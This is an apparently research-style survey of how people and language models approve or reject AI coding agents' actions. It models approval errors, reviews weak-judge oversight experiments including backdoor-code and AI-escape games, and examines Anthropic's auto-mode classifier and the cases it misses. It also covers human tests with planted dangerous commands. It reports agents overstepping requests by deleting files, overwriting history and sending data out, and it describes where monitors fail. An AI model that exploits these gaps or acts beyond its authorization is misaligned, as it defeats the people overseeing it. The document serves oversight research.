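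The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to do so, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also produced more false alarms, as a lower criterion would. Higher stakes help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but prevalence still influenced them more than reward did. An operator could copy the burst method by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests and telling users which ones they missed, but users would also reject more requests needlessly.

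### Safer agents and less watchful approvers

How much danger an approver expects depends largely on the agent's record. When developers make an agent safer, its approver sees fewer dangerous proposals and has good reason to become less suspicious. Making the agent safer therefore lowers *p* but raises α in the product *p*α.

Take the same approver with d′ = 2, and suppose they bear the full cost of a miss, 100 times that of a false reject. They always use the best criterion for the agent in front of them. Over 1,000 requests:

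| Dangerous proposals | α | Dangerous actions that run | Safe actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4% | 1.4 | 523 |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 | 158 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.6 | 16 |

Making the agent ten times safer slightly increases the number of dangerous actions that run. The approver isn't making a mistake. They had to reject more than half of the original agent's safe actions to stay safe, but with the safer agent they accept slightly more danger so that they can interrupt far less often. The total harm from running dangerous actions and rejecting safe ones falls by about half.

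The third agent is so safe that a less watchful approver can't cancel out the improvement. Because α can't exceed 100%, the number of dangerous actions that run is certain to fall if the new base rate is below the old *p*α, which is 0.14% for the first agent. An agent with a base rate of 0.1% therefore does less harm than the first even if its approver accepts everything, provided that its dangerous actions are no more serious. Between 0.14% and 10%, the outcome depends on how the approver reacts. A simulation that carries α = 1.4% over from the first agent to the second would predict a tenfold drop in harm, which would not happen with this approver.

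## Language models weaker than the agent as approvers

Every approver so far has followed a formula whose numbers the researcher chose. A language model can replace the formula, and the researcher then measures its errors instead of setting them. A model weaker than the agent resembles a person supervising a system more capable than they are. Some products also use a language model as the approver, so a researcher can test the real approver directly.

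### Errors that depend on the content

A model has to read the request, so its errors depend on how the request looks, unlike those of an approver that flips labels. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks for *Shall We Approve?* in which a user makes a routine request, such as deploying a project, and the tool that does the job also destroys a file the user never mentioned. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

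When the approver, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, saw only the command, it blocked 53 of the 102 safe twins. It blocked all 50 that ran a script or a compiled program directly, but only 3 of the 52 that went through a build command. A simulated approver with a fixed β of 52% would match the overall rate but spread the errors evenly over both groups.

A researcher can also vary the approver's strength relative to the agent's by swapping either model. A model doesn't tire, because each request can go to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier ones, but it may still be inconsistent. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five models the same prompts three times each. Two Claude Opus models changed their verdict in about 1% of cases, and MiniMax M2.5 did so in 16.8%. A researcher can therefore measure how often an approver repeats its first verdict when an agent resubmits a rejected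 action.

### Three kinds of capability gap

A researcher can make the approver weaker than the agent in three ways, each of which represents a different kind of supervisor.

| Gap | How to create it | Whom it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Use a less capable model as the approver | Someone with less expertise than the agent |
| Less context | Withhold files or earlier steps | Someone who reads only the prompt |
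| No tools | Don't let the approver open files or run anything | Someone who doesn't investigate |

Wu and colleagues varied all three to some extent. In some conditions, software first ran the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gave the approver a short record of what happened, such as files changed, credentials read and connections attempted. The approver had no tools to gather this information itself. If the approver rejected the command, the software restored the earlier copy.

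| What the approver had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and recorded effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and recorded effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Weaker model, full conversation | 25.5% | 53.9% |
| Weaker model, full conversation and recorded effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

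The harm column only approximates α, because the agent sometimes avoided harm without help. With no approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

Adding the conversation reduced harm but led the approver to block more safe twins, as a lower criterion for blocking would. Adding the record of effects reduced both harm and the blocking of safe twins for the stronger model. When that model instead predicted the effects by reading the files the command refers to, harm fell just as much, but the model got no better at recognizing safe twins.

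The weaker model used the record less well. It blocked far fewer safe twins, but harm rose by eight tasks. That rise could be chance because each condition ran only once. In this experiment, an approver without evidence mostly erred by rejecting safe commands, while a weaker approver with evidence often approved damaging commands even when the damage was visible in the record. Using a smaller model to simulate a capable user who doesn't open the files may therefore produce the wrong mix of α and β.

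More context can also make an approver worse. Given the record, the stronger approver let 8 tasks end in harm when it read the whole conversation, but only 1 when it read just the command. The conversation may have given it reasons to accept. However, the users in these tasks never wanted the damaged file changed, so the approver didn't need their messages. In ordinary work, it needs them to tell a requested deletion from an unwanted one.

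### Weak judges of strong models

Researchers first studied weak judges as a way to train AI systems more capable than people, a problem known as scalable oversight. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used nine sets of two-answer questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for an answer, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones. For three of the sets, the judge couldn't read the article that contained the answer.

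One of their setups closely resembles an approval gate. The stronger model argues for the answer it believes and replies to the judge's questions. It chose the right answer for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. Kenton and colleagues report that it convinced the judges equally well whether it was right or wrong. For an approver, this would mean α equals 1 − β, so questioning the agent would offer no more protection than rejecting actions at random.

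In another setup, a second copy of the stronger model argued for the opposite answer. The judges then caught many more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. The equivalent at an approval gate would be a second model that argues against each proposed action.

Debate helped most when the judge couldn't read the article. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, it did about as well answering alone. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, gained nothing from debate even when the article was hidden. All the judges did best on those questions when they could read the article, which fits the later finding that a record of effects helps an approver more than extra conversation. The models are now old, so the comparisons between setups are more useful than the accuracy figures. No people took part, and the models' training had encouraged honesty, which may have made them worse at arguing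 for wrong answers.

### Oversight success as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put a number on the capability gap. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict who will win from the difference between two players' scores. One model plays the "Guard" and another plays the "Houdini", which tries to defeat the Guard's oversight. The Guard wins with probability

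Pr(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

where *E*_G and *E*_H are the two players' ratings at that particular game. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. If it is 200 points behind, its chance is 24%, and at 400 points it is 9%.

The paper distinguishes a model's rating at a game from its general ability, which it measures with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It assumes that the game rating stays flat below some minimum level of general ability, then rises linearly until further ability no longer helps. The slope differs between games and between the two roles, Guard and Houdini. If Guards improve faster than Houdinis as models get more capable, the game becomes easier to oversee.

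They fitted these lines for four games and estimated how often oversight would succeed when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's:

| Game | The Guard's task | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side of an argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behavior in a program | 10.0% |
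| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random. Success generally falls further as the gap grows.

These estimates also allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step, and every step has to succeed. Suppose the lines have a slope of 1 and the Guard, though 400 points behind the Houdini in general ability, has the same rating at the game. Oversight in a single step then succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With two intermediate models, all three steps succeed 56% of the time. The percentages in the table use the best number of steps for each game, so a single weak approver at a gate would do no better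 than them.

The Backdoor Code results are evidence against converting a gap in ratings into a value for α. To win, the Houdini has to write a backdoor that works and get it past the Guard. Stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but those that worked were no more likely to get past the Guard. In an approval gate, this would correspond to a higher base rate of dangerous actions with the same α. The Houdinis were also instructed to defeat oversight, whereas many dangerous actions at a gate are honest mistakes.

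*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gets better results from weak overseers by combining penalties from several of them and continually adjusting how cautious the system is as outcomes come in. With a target of 10% violations, a stronger adversarial agent broke the rules 9.7% of the time on programming tasks from SWE-bench and 10.9% of the time in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that tests for unethical choices. The target limits how often harm happens, so it controls something closer to *p*α than to α.

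The guarantee behind these figures assumes that the system receives feedback after every step on whether a violation occurred. The guarantee weakens only gradually if this feedback is late or somewhat unreliable, but approvers of real actions often get none. The method also controls a long-run average, so it is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### How Anthropic's auto mode classifier works

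The classifier that Anthropic introduced with auto mode in March 2026 is a model approver in daily use, and auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions. At launch the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is smaller than the company's Opus models. Anthropic also deliberately gives it less context than the agent has. It handles an action as follows:

1. Claude Code sends the classifier shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files outside the project.
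2. The software removes the agent's own messages and everything its tools returned. The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.
3. The first stage answers with a single word, without reasoning. If it doesn't object, the action runs.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the second stage gets the same material with instructions to reason carefully before deciding.
5. If the second stage also objects, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block.

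The instructions include more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, weakening security or skipping a review on shared systems. A few exceptions follow, and then the classifier must decide whether the user authorized this action. These rules would block the branch deletion described earlier.

Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user already agreed. This removes *c*, the agent's stated confidence, from the general acceptance function. In the company's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's request. When the company removed the user's messages as well as the agent's, the classifier let through the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

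Tool outputs are also where an attacker's instructions usually enter, so removing them keeps those instructions away from the classifier. (A separate check scans the outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like an attack.) Without the outputs, though, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up.

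### What the two stages achieve

Anthropic tested the classifier on the 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, the 52 cases of overstepping mentioned earlier, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| β on real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| α on real overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |
| α on artificial data theft | 1.8% | 5.7% |

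The second stage can only overturn rejections, so its value depends on which ones it overturns. These figures imply that, on real actions, it overturned about 95% of the mistaken rejections and 11% of the correct ones, so it distinguished between them well. Without the second stage, the classifier would interrupt safe work about twenty times as often.

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found the cases in sessions where an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these same cases, which probably makes the 6.6% too optimistic.

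In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but mistakenly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier might accept a command that overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

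### A test on ambiguous requests

An independent test in April 2026 gave much worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for AmPermBench, a benchmark of tasks in running and maintaining software systems. Each prompt makes the user's aim clear but leaves the action's exact target, scope or risk unclear. The test produced 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0% of the dangerous ones ran (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

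This figure covers 253 actions, but the classifier never reviewed 93 of them because they were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows by design. On the other 160, α was 70.3% and β was 31.9%.

The earlier formula for the share of dangerous actions that run, (1 − *h*) + *h*α, separates the two causes. If 81.0% ran and α was 70.3%, the classifier never reviewed about 36% of the dangerous actions, and these would have run even with a perfect classifier. If it had reviewed everything with the same α, 70.3% would still have run. Incomplete review therefore adds only about 11 percentage points to the 81%, and most of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from the actions the classifier did review.

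On those actions, it blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so it did no better than an approver who vetoes at random. This fits Anthropic's account of the misses, which is that the classifier is weak at deciding whether the user's words cover a particular action. AmPermBench makes that unclear. A careful person could ask what the user meant, but the classifier can only allow or block.

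Ji and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test and say it doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures. Neither 17% nor 70.3% is the classifier's true α, since real work contains both clear and ambiguous requests in unknown proportions. A simulation could give the two kinds of request separate error rates and vary their proportions.

Better evidence might help more than a stricter classifier. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on SABER, a benchmark of 682 development tasks in which carrying out the request carelessly causes harm. They used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier's model, so their results don't measure the version Anthropic ships. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks. It fell to 10.0% when they replaced the classifier with their own approver, which used the same model but also received the record of effects. The replacement also received the conversation, so the record may not account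 for the whole reduction.

### Detailed explanations and false rejections

Anthropic removed the agent's messages mainly because they might persuade the classifier to accept too much. Chen and colleagues found that an account of the agent's work can have the opposite effect. They had five models review an assistant's restaurant recommendations, which had to meet several criteria, such as good food and a low price. Half of the recommendations broke one criterion, and in each of those cases one of the customer reviews shown revealed the problem. The researchers told the models that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should check its claims.

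The recommendation came either alone or with one of three accounts of how the assistant had reached it. The shortest listed four general steps. A longer one listed each criterion as checked by the assistant. The longest added a claim that the assistant had verified one criterion again, and this claim was false whenever the recommendation was wrong. A template produced all three accounts, so every model got the same text.

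The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations whichever account they got, but three of them rejected many more good ones when the account was detailed. The table compares results with no account to results with the longest account. In the unlabeled condition, the reviews didn't show which restaurant they were about.

| Model | Good recommendations rejected, reviews unlabeled | Good recommendations rejected, reviews labeled |
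|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Two Claude Opus models | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | little change |

The average β across all five models with unlabeled reviews rose from 39% to 60%. Their d′ hardly changed, so they were still about as good at telling good recommendations from bad ones but rejected more readily. In about 60% of the false rejections, the model's output stated that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. These statements disappeared when the reviews were labeled. In many of the remaining false rejections, the model treated a criterion as unmet because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

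A model's stated confidence doesn't always reveal these mistakes. Qwen3-Next's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was nearly 16 points lower when it was wrong, so a gate could send its low-confidence rejections to a person.

With unlabeled reviews, a detailed account lowered the miss rate from 1.4% to zero. Chen and colleagues calculate that this justifies the extra false rejections only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false rejection. They assume that half of the recommendations are bad. If 1% were bad, a miss would have to do about 1,500 times as much harm as a false rejection.

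People usually became more willing to accept an answer when the machine sounded convincing, so a model like Qwen3-Next would be a poor substitute for a person who defers to the agent. However, the finding covers only 19 tasks, and the evidence of the error was visible in all of them. A confident account could still make a model accept dangerous actions more often if the danger is hidden, as it often is at an approval gate.

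### One intervention before an irreversible action

Even a well-timed objection doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studied agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop, handling refunds, recalls and damaged stock. The agents weren't malicious, but they overlooked things such as an updated policy. A supervising model followed a recorded run and could step in once, just before an irreversible action such as a refund or an email. It could replace the action with another, rather than accept or reject it, and the original agent then carried on alone.

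The supervisors saw 62 runs that had failed and 25 that had succeeded, without knowing which were which. Canale and Soulis ran each continuation five times. Because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help, they also restarted it from the same point with its original action and subtracted that success rate. When they restarted failed runs at random points with no correction, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. A simulation of an approval gate without this control would attribute those successes to the approver.

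| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it stepped in | Gain in success on failing runs | Successful runs in which it stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

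All five supervisors were nearly perfect when judged only by whether they stepped in, but their interventions rescued fewer than half of the failing runs. A simulation that counts every rejection of a bad action as a success would not capture this difference.

The false-alarm rate is lower per request than per run. A run had about 17 points at which the supervisor could step in. If the successful runs also had about 17 and errors were independent, GPT-6 Luna's 8 false alarms in 25 runs would correspond to a β of about 2%. The false alarms also did little damage, because the agent could usually still finish the task.

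GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45.2 points when it had the complete record of each failed run and was told that the run had failed, but by only 30.6 points when it had to decide during the run. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference. During live runs, GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early and tell the agent to read something, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later. Researchers who want to use a model as an approver should therefore test it on pending actions, because skill at explaining past failures may not carry over.

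Most of these supervisors weren't weaker than the agents, since Canale and Soulis used small models as agents to keep the repeated runs fast. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also served as one of the agents, was the closest to an even match, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from the best supervisor's. An approver clearly weaker than its agent would probably rescue fewer runs than any of these five.

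## How often people approve dangerous actions when tested

Researchers can measure the error rates of a language model approver on thousands of requests. Measuring people's error rates is harder, because somebody has to plant dangerous requests among ordinary ones and record the answers. Several studies did this in 2026 and found values of α from 24% to 86%. Approver models differ in where they put people's α within that range and in which factors change it.

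### One dangerous command per session

The 86% comes from the planted-command test that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

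Of the 1,053 testers, 143 rejected the command, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval roughly 11.6% to 15.8%), so α was 86.4%. In any simulation that uses an oracle approver, α is far lower.

There are good reasons not to treat 86.4% as the α of ordinary users. Anthropic sells the product and published the figure while announcing that its classifier would replace the user as the default approver. The testers had nothing of their own at risk and little reason to protect a machine they knew was disposable, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made some of them more careful than usual. It is also unclear how well they understood shell commands, since Anthropic's article calls them professional testers and its chart caption calls them paid developers.

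The result is hard to reconcile with the stakes-dependent approver, who should almost never accept a clearly dangerous command. Even if the stakes for these testers were close to zero, the logistic curve gives only 50% acceptance at zero stakes, so the model must also include a strong general tendency to approve.

Anthropic gives no false-reject rate for the testers, which makes it impossible to separate their ability from their suspicion. Very different approvers would produce the same α:

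| Safe prompts rejected (β) | Implied d′ | Kind of approver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | Can recognize danger but hardly ever rejects anything |
| 3% | 0.8 | Recognizes danger poorly |
| 13.6% | 0 | Rejects at random |

The approver in the top row resembles the one described earlier, who misses nine dangerous actions in ten because danger is rare and a miss is no worse than a needless rejection. That policy is sensible for testers who lose nothing by approving a dangerous action, and better incentives might change it. The approver in the middle row, whose β is the rejection rate for all permission prompts in daily use, would need clearer evidence or more time to read it to improve.

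### Whether the decline is fatigue

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A fatigue model predicts this kind of decline, which a fixed error rate can't produce.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who accept prompts without reading them get through more prompts in an hour, so they may be overrepresented among those who reached 50 prompts. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and catch 25% of dangerous commands, while the rest click quickly and catch 5%, however long they work. If only the quick clickers reach the fiftieth prompt, the catch rate falls from 17% early in the session to 5% at that point without anyone getting tired.

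Longer sessions may also involve harder tasks or longer commands, and 50 harmless prompts in a row give a tester good reason to trust the agent. A tester who defers to the agent because of that trust wouldn't necessarily stop after a break.

A better experiment would give every tester the same number of prompts, place the dangerous command at random among them, and track β over the session. If the testers rejected 3% of safe prompts early on and their d′ stayed the same, a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% would mean that β fell to about 0.5%. If β instead stayed at 3%, the same fall would mean that d′ dropped from 0.9 to 0.2 and the testers had nearly stopped distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

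Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains few of the misses. Testers accepted about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, so α would have been about 83% instead of 86.4% if they had stayed at that rate.

Fatigue matters less to the design of a gate if the reviewer catches few dangerous actions to begin with. Turan assumes a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first, so tiring that reviewer loses a lot of protection. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. About 89% of Turan's dangerous actions would then run if the gate held 80 requests for review, and 90% if it held all 125. Holding fewer requests is still slightly safer, but neither gate protects much.

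Yan's study allows a small test of whether people accept fewer overreach actions when they get fewer prompts. One group answered a prompt for each of the day's 18 actions. Another answered only 10 because a model had already allowed 8 harmless ones. Both groups saw all 7 overreach actions. The first group accepted 40.3% of them and the second 46.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Cutting prompts by almost half therefore brought no visible improvement, but 18 prompts in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

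Code review provides evidence over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

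Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: justified trust in the agents, a growing workload, and habituation, in which reviewers approve by reflex after many good experiences. They favor habituation under a growing workload, because they expect reviewers with justified trust to inspect the code as closely as before. The fall in comments is weak evidence for this, because better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. Experience predicted approval much better than the calendar date did, which counts against a general improvement in the agents, but reviewers may also learn with experience which tasks to give an agent. The study didn't directly measure code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show that more bad changes got through.

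If habituation is the cause, it builds up over months. Zhang and colleagues' simulated expert, who starts every session fresh, would miss it completely.

### Permission prompts in daily use

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the agent's plans. Neither figure measures α, but the difference is a problem for any model in which the approver has a single general tendency to approve. It is also a problem for a model in which approval depends only on the number of earlier requests, unless plans come much earlier in a session than permission prompts.

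Plans and permission prompts differ in ways that probably affect how often users reject them. A plan describes the work in plain language before it begins, when changing direction is easy. A permission prompt shows a command partway through work that the user often wants finished. Comparing how often users reject plans early and late in a session would show whether they become less willing to reject requests in general or only commands.

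Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically allows some shell commands as of June 2026. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many more let the agent run any Python or Node program, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

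In those sessions, the share of dangerous actions that the gate holds, *h*, is close to zero, so the user's α hardly matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found a similar pattern in 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. These reports can't be used to estimate how often each setting leads to damage, because people don't file reports when an agent works properly. They suggest that simulations should include users who switch the gate off. A model of fatigue that only lowers the catch rate leaves out one of the main ways people respond to annoying prompts.

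Users who have something to lose also approve dangerous actions. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from customers who had agreed to this use of their data. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, a model found a harmful action that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database and that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This percentage isn't α either, because it leaves out the harmful actions that users rejected.

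### Giving the approver more evidence

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when the approval screen shows them more information. Their 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, 6 of them unsafe, for 960 decisions. Each person used one of four interfaces. The first, a conventional prompt, gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the request, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and showed their combined effect. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The approver still had to decide whether that broke the restriction.

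| Interface | α | β | d′ | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

(The values of d′ follow from α and β.)

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. After adjustment, the ledger lowered α by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but this advantage is uncertain because the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people accepted it in 7 of 30 decisions with each interface. These are the cases where explaining the combined effect should help most, although 30 decisions per interface are too few to rule out a benefit.

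People also became more suspicious when shown more evidence, so they rejected more safe requests. If people using the conventional prompt had rejected as many safe requests as the ledger users did, without getting any better at recognizing danger, α would have fallen from 55% to about 43%. The remaining drop to 24% reflects the higher d′. The increase in d′ of about 0.5 has a standard error of nearly 0.3 even if every decision is independent, so it is less certain than the fall in α.

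A model with fixed error rates can't represent this experiment, since both rates changed with the interface. The results favor models in which decisions depend on *x*, the evidence on the screen. Such models should also include the time people spend reviewing. At the median times, a person would take about 27 minutes to review 100 requests with the conventional prompt and 55 with the ledger. These volunteers had no other work to do, so they may have read far more of the evidence than a busy user would.

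More evidence can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies of displays that show an agent's steps. People missed errors with the existing display, and a redesigned one raised their confidence, especially when they were wrong. In the ledger study, confidence matched accuracy better with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. But every statement in the ledger was correct. Hossain and colleagues call for a test with deliberately false statements, since an approver who relies on a wrong summary could do worse than one who sees only the conventional prompt.

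### When people disagree that an action is dangerous

Yan's participants judged everyday actions such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Among those who decided on each action individually, acceptance ranged from 20.6% for a public post about the user's trip to 88.2% for a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The call counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many people would welcome it. Excluding the call lowers α for this group from 40.3% to 32.4%.

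A difference in standards can't explain all of these approvals. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants whether an assistant should carry out certain actions automatically, ask first or never do them. Some people then wrote standing rules for whole categories of action, and most chose "ask". Their "ask" rules later led to prompts for 56 overreach actions they had earlier marked "never", and they accepted 24.

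People sometimes approve actions that go against their own earlier preferences. Deference fits better than fatigue as an explanation, because the agent had turned an abstract possibility into a specific, apparently helpful next step, and the session was probably too short to tire people. The details may also have changed people's minds for good reasons, or people may have felt that little was at stake because it was a simulation.

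Participants with standing rules accepted 66.8% of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 40.3% for participants who reviewed every action individually. This comparison isn't randomized, since the first group saw prompts only for actions covered by their own "ask" rules. Even so, modelers shouldn't assume that α stays the same when users can choose which requests they see.

### A browser game with 409,000 decisions

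scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a short browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players made about 409,000 decisions in over 40,000 runs. Around 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed about a third of them.

The game's results are weak evidence about α in ordinary work. The players chose to take part and knew they were looking for threats. Many probably came from a technology forum that had discussed the game, and repeat players could learn the commands. The comparisons between commands are more useful, because players judged the commands under much the same conditions.

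| Kind of threat | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive commands | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |

Players approved `npm run analyze` more often than any other dangerous command, 64.7% of the time. The command runs a script stored in the project, and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The script's text appeared in the agent's log just above the prompt. Players approved three disguised commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran untrusted code.

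Players also made the opposite error, blocking safe commands that looked alarming. They blocked 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output, which the next build would recreate. Together, these results support modeling the approver as someone who responds to an action's apparent stakes and often misjudges the real ones. Using a single α and β for all commands would hide both patterns.

A single α for all players fails too. A typical run had three or four threats. If every player had missed each threat independently with probability one third, players would have caught every threat in about 24% of runs and missed them all in about 2%. Instead, they caught every threat in 35.2% of runs and approved every command in 7%. Differences in run length may explain some of this spread, but drawing a separate α for each simulated user would fit the game better. Some of the perfect scores came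 from players who blocked a great deal. Players caught every threat and blocked at most one in five safe commands in only 20.8% of runs.

The miss rate fell over the first few commands of a run and rose again towards the end. The later rise is a possible sign of fatigue, according to scalex.dev, but a run averaged only about ten commands. The site also suggests that players may have rushed as the clock ran out.

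### When people expect danger

The studies differ most in how often danger appeared and whether people were looking for it:

| Test | Requests that were dangerous | What people were doing | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | Coding | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | Reviewing requests | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 50% | Reviewing requests | 24% |
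| Yan, every action prompted | 39% | Reviewing requests | 40% |
| Browser game | About 34% | Looking for threats | About 34% |

Anthropic's testers did much worse than the people in Hossain and colleagues' study, even though Anthropic's commands were supposed to be clearly dangerous and many of the requests in the study looked innocent without the agent's history. This suggests that people's expectations and incentives probably matter a great deal.

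The prevalence effect described earlier could account for most of the gap. When cancer was rare, radiologists' criterion for reporting it rose by about 0.65. The same shift in Hossain and colleagues' study would raise α from 55% to 78% with the conventional prompt, and from 24% to 48% with the ledger. A shift of almost 1 would bring the conventional prompt to Anthropic's 86%. These calculations assume that d′ stays the same when danger is rare, which nobody has tested for approval prompts. If it does, the ledger would probably still help in daily use, but a simulation of daily use shouldn't set α as low as 24%.

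*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that expectation matters. In the study, 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 27.8% of these silent defects in the first round of three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had actually performed, they fixed 51.4% in the second round. A model that included only fatigue would predict a decline. Some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than from the feedback.

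The extra caution after a visible failure may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the failed task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall difference between silent defects before and after a visible failure. If the pattern is real, a simulated approver needs a memory of recent failures that fades with each success, which neither a fixed α nor a steady decline would capture.

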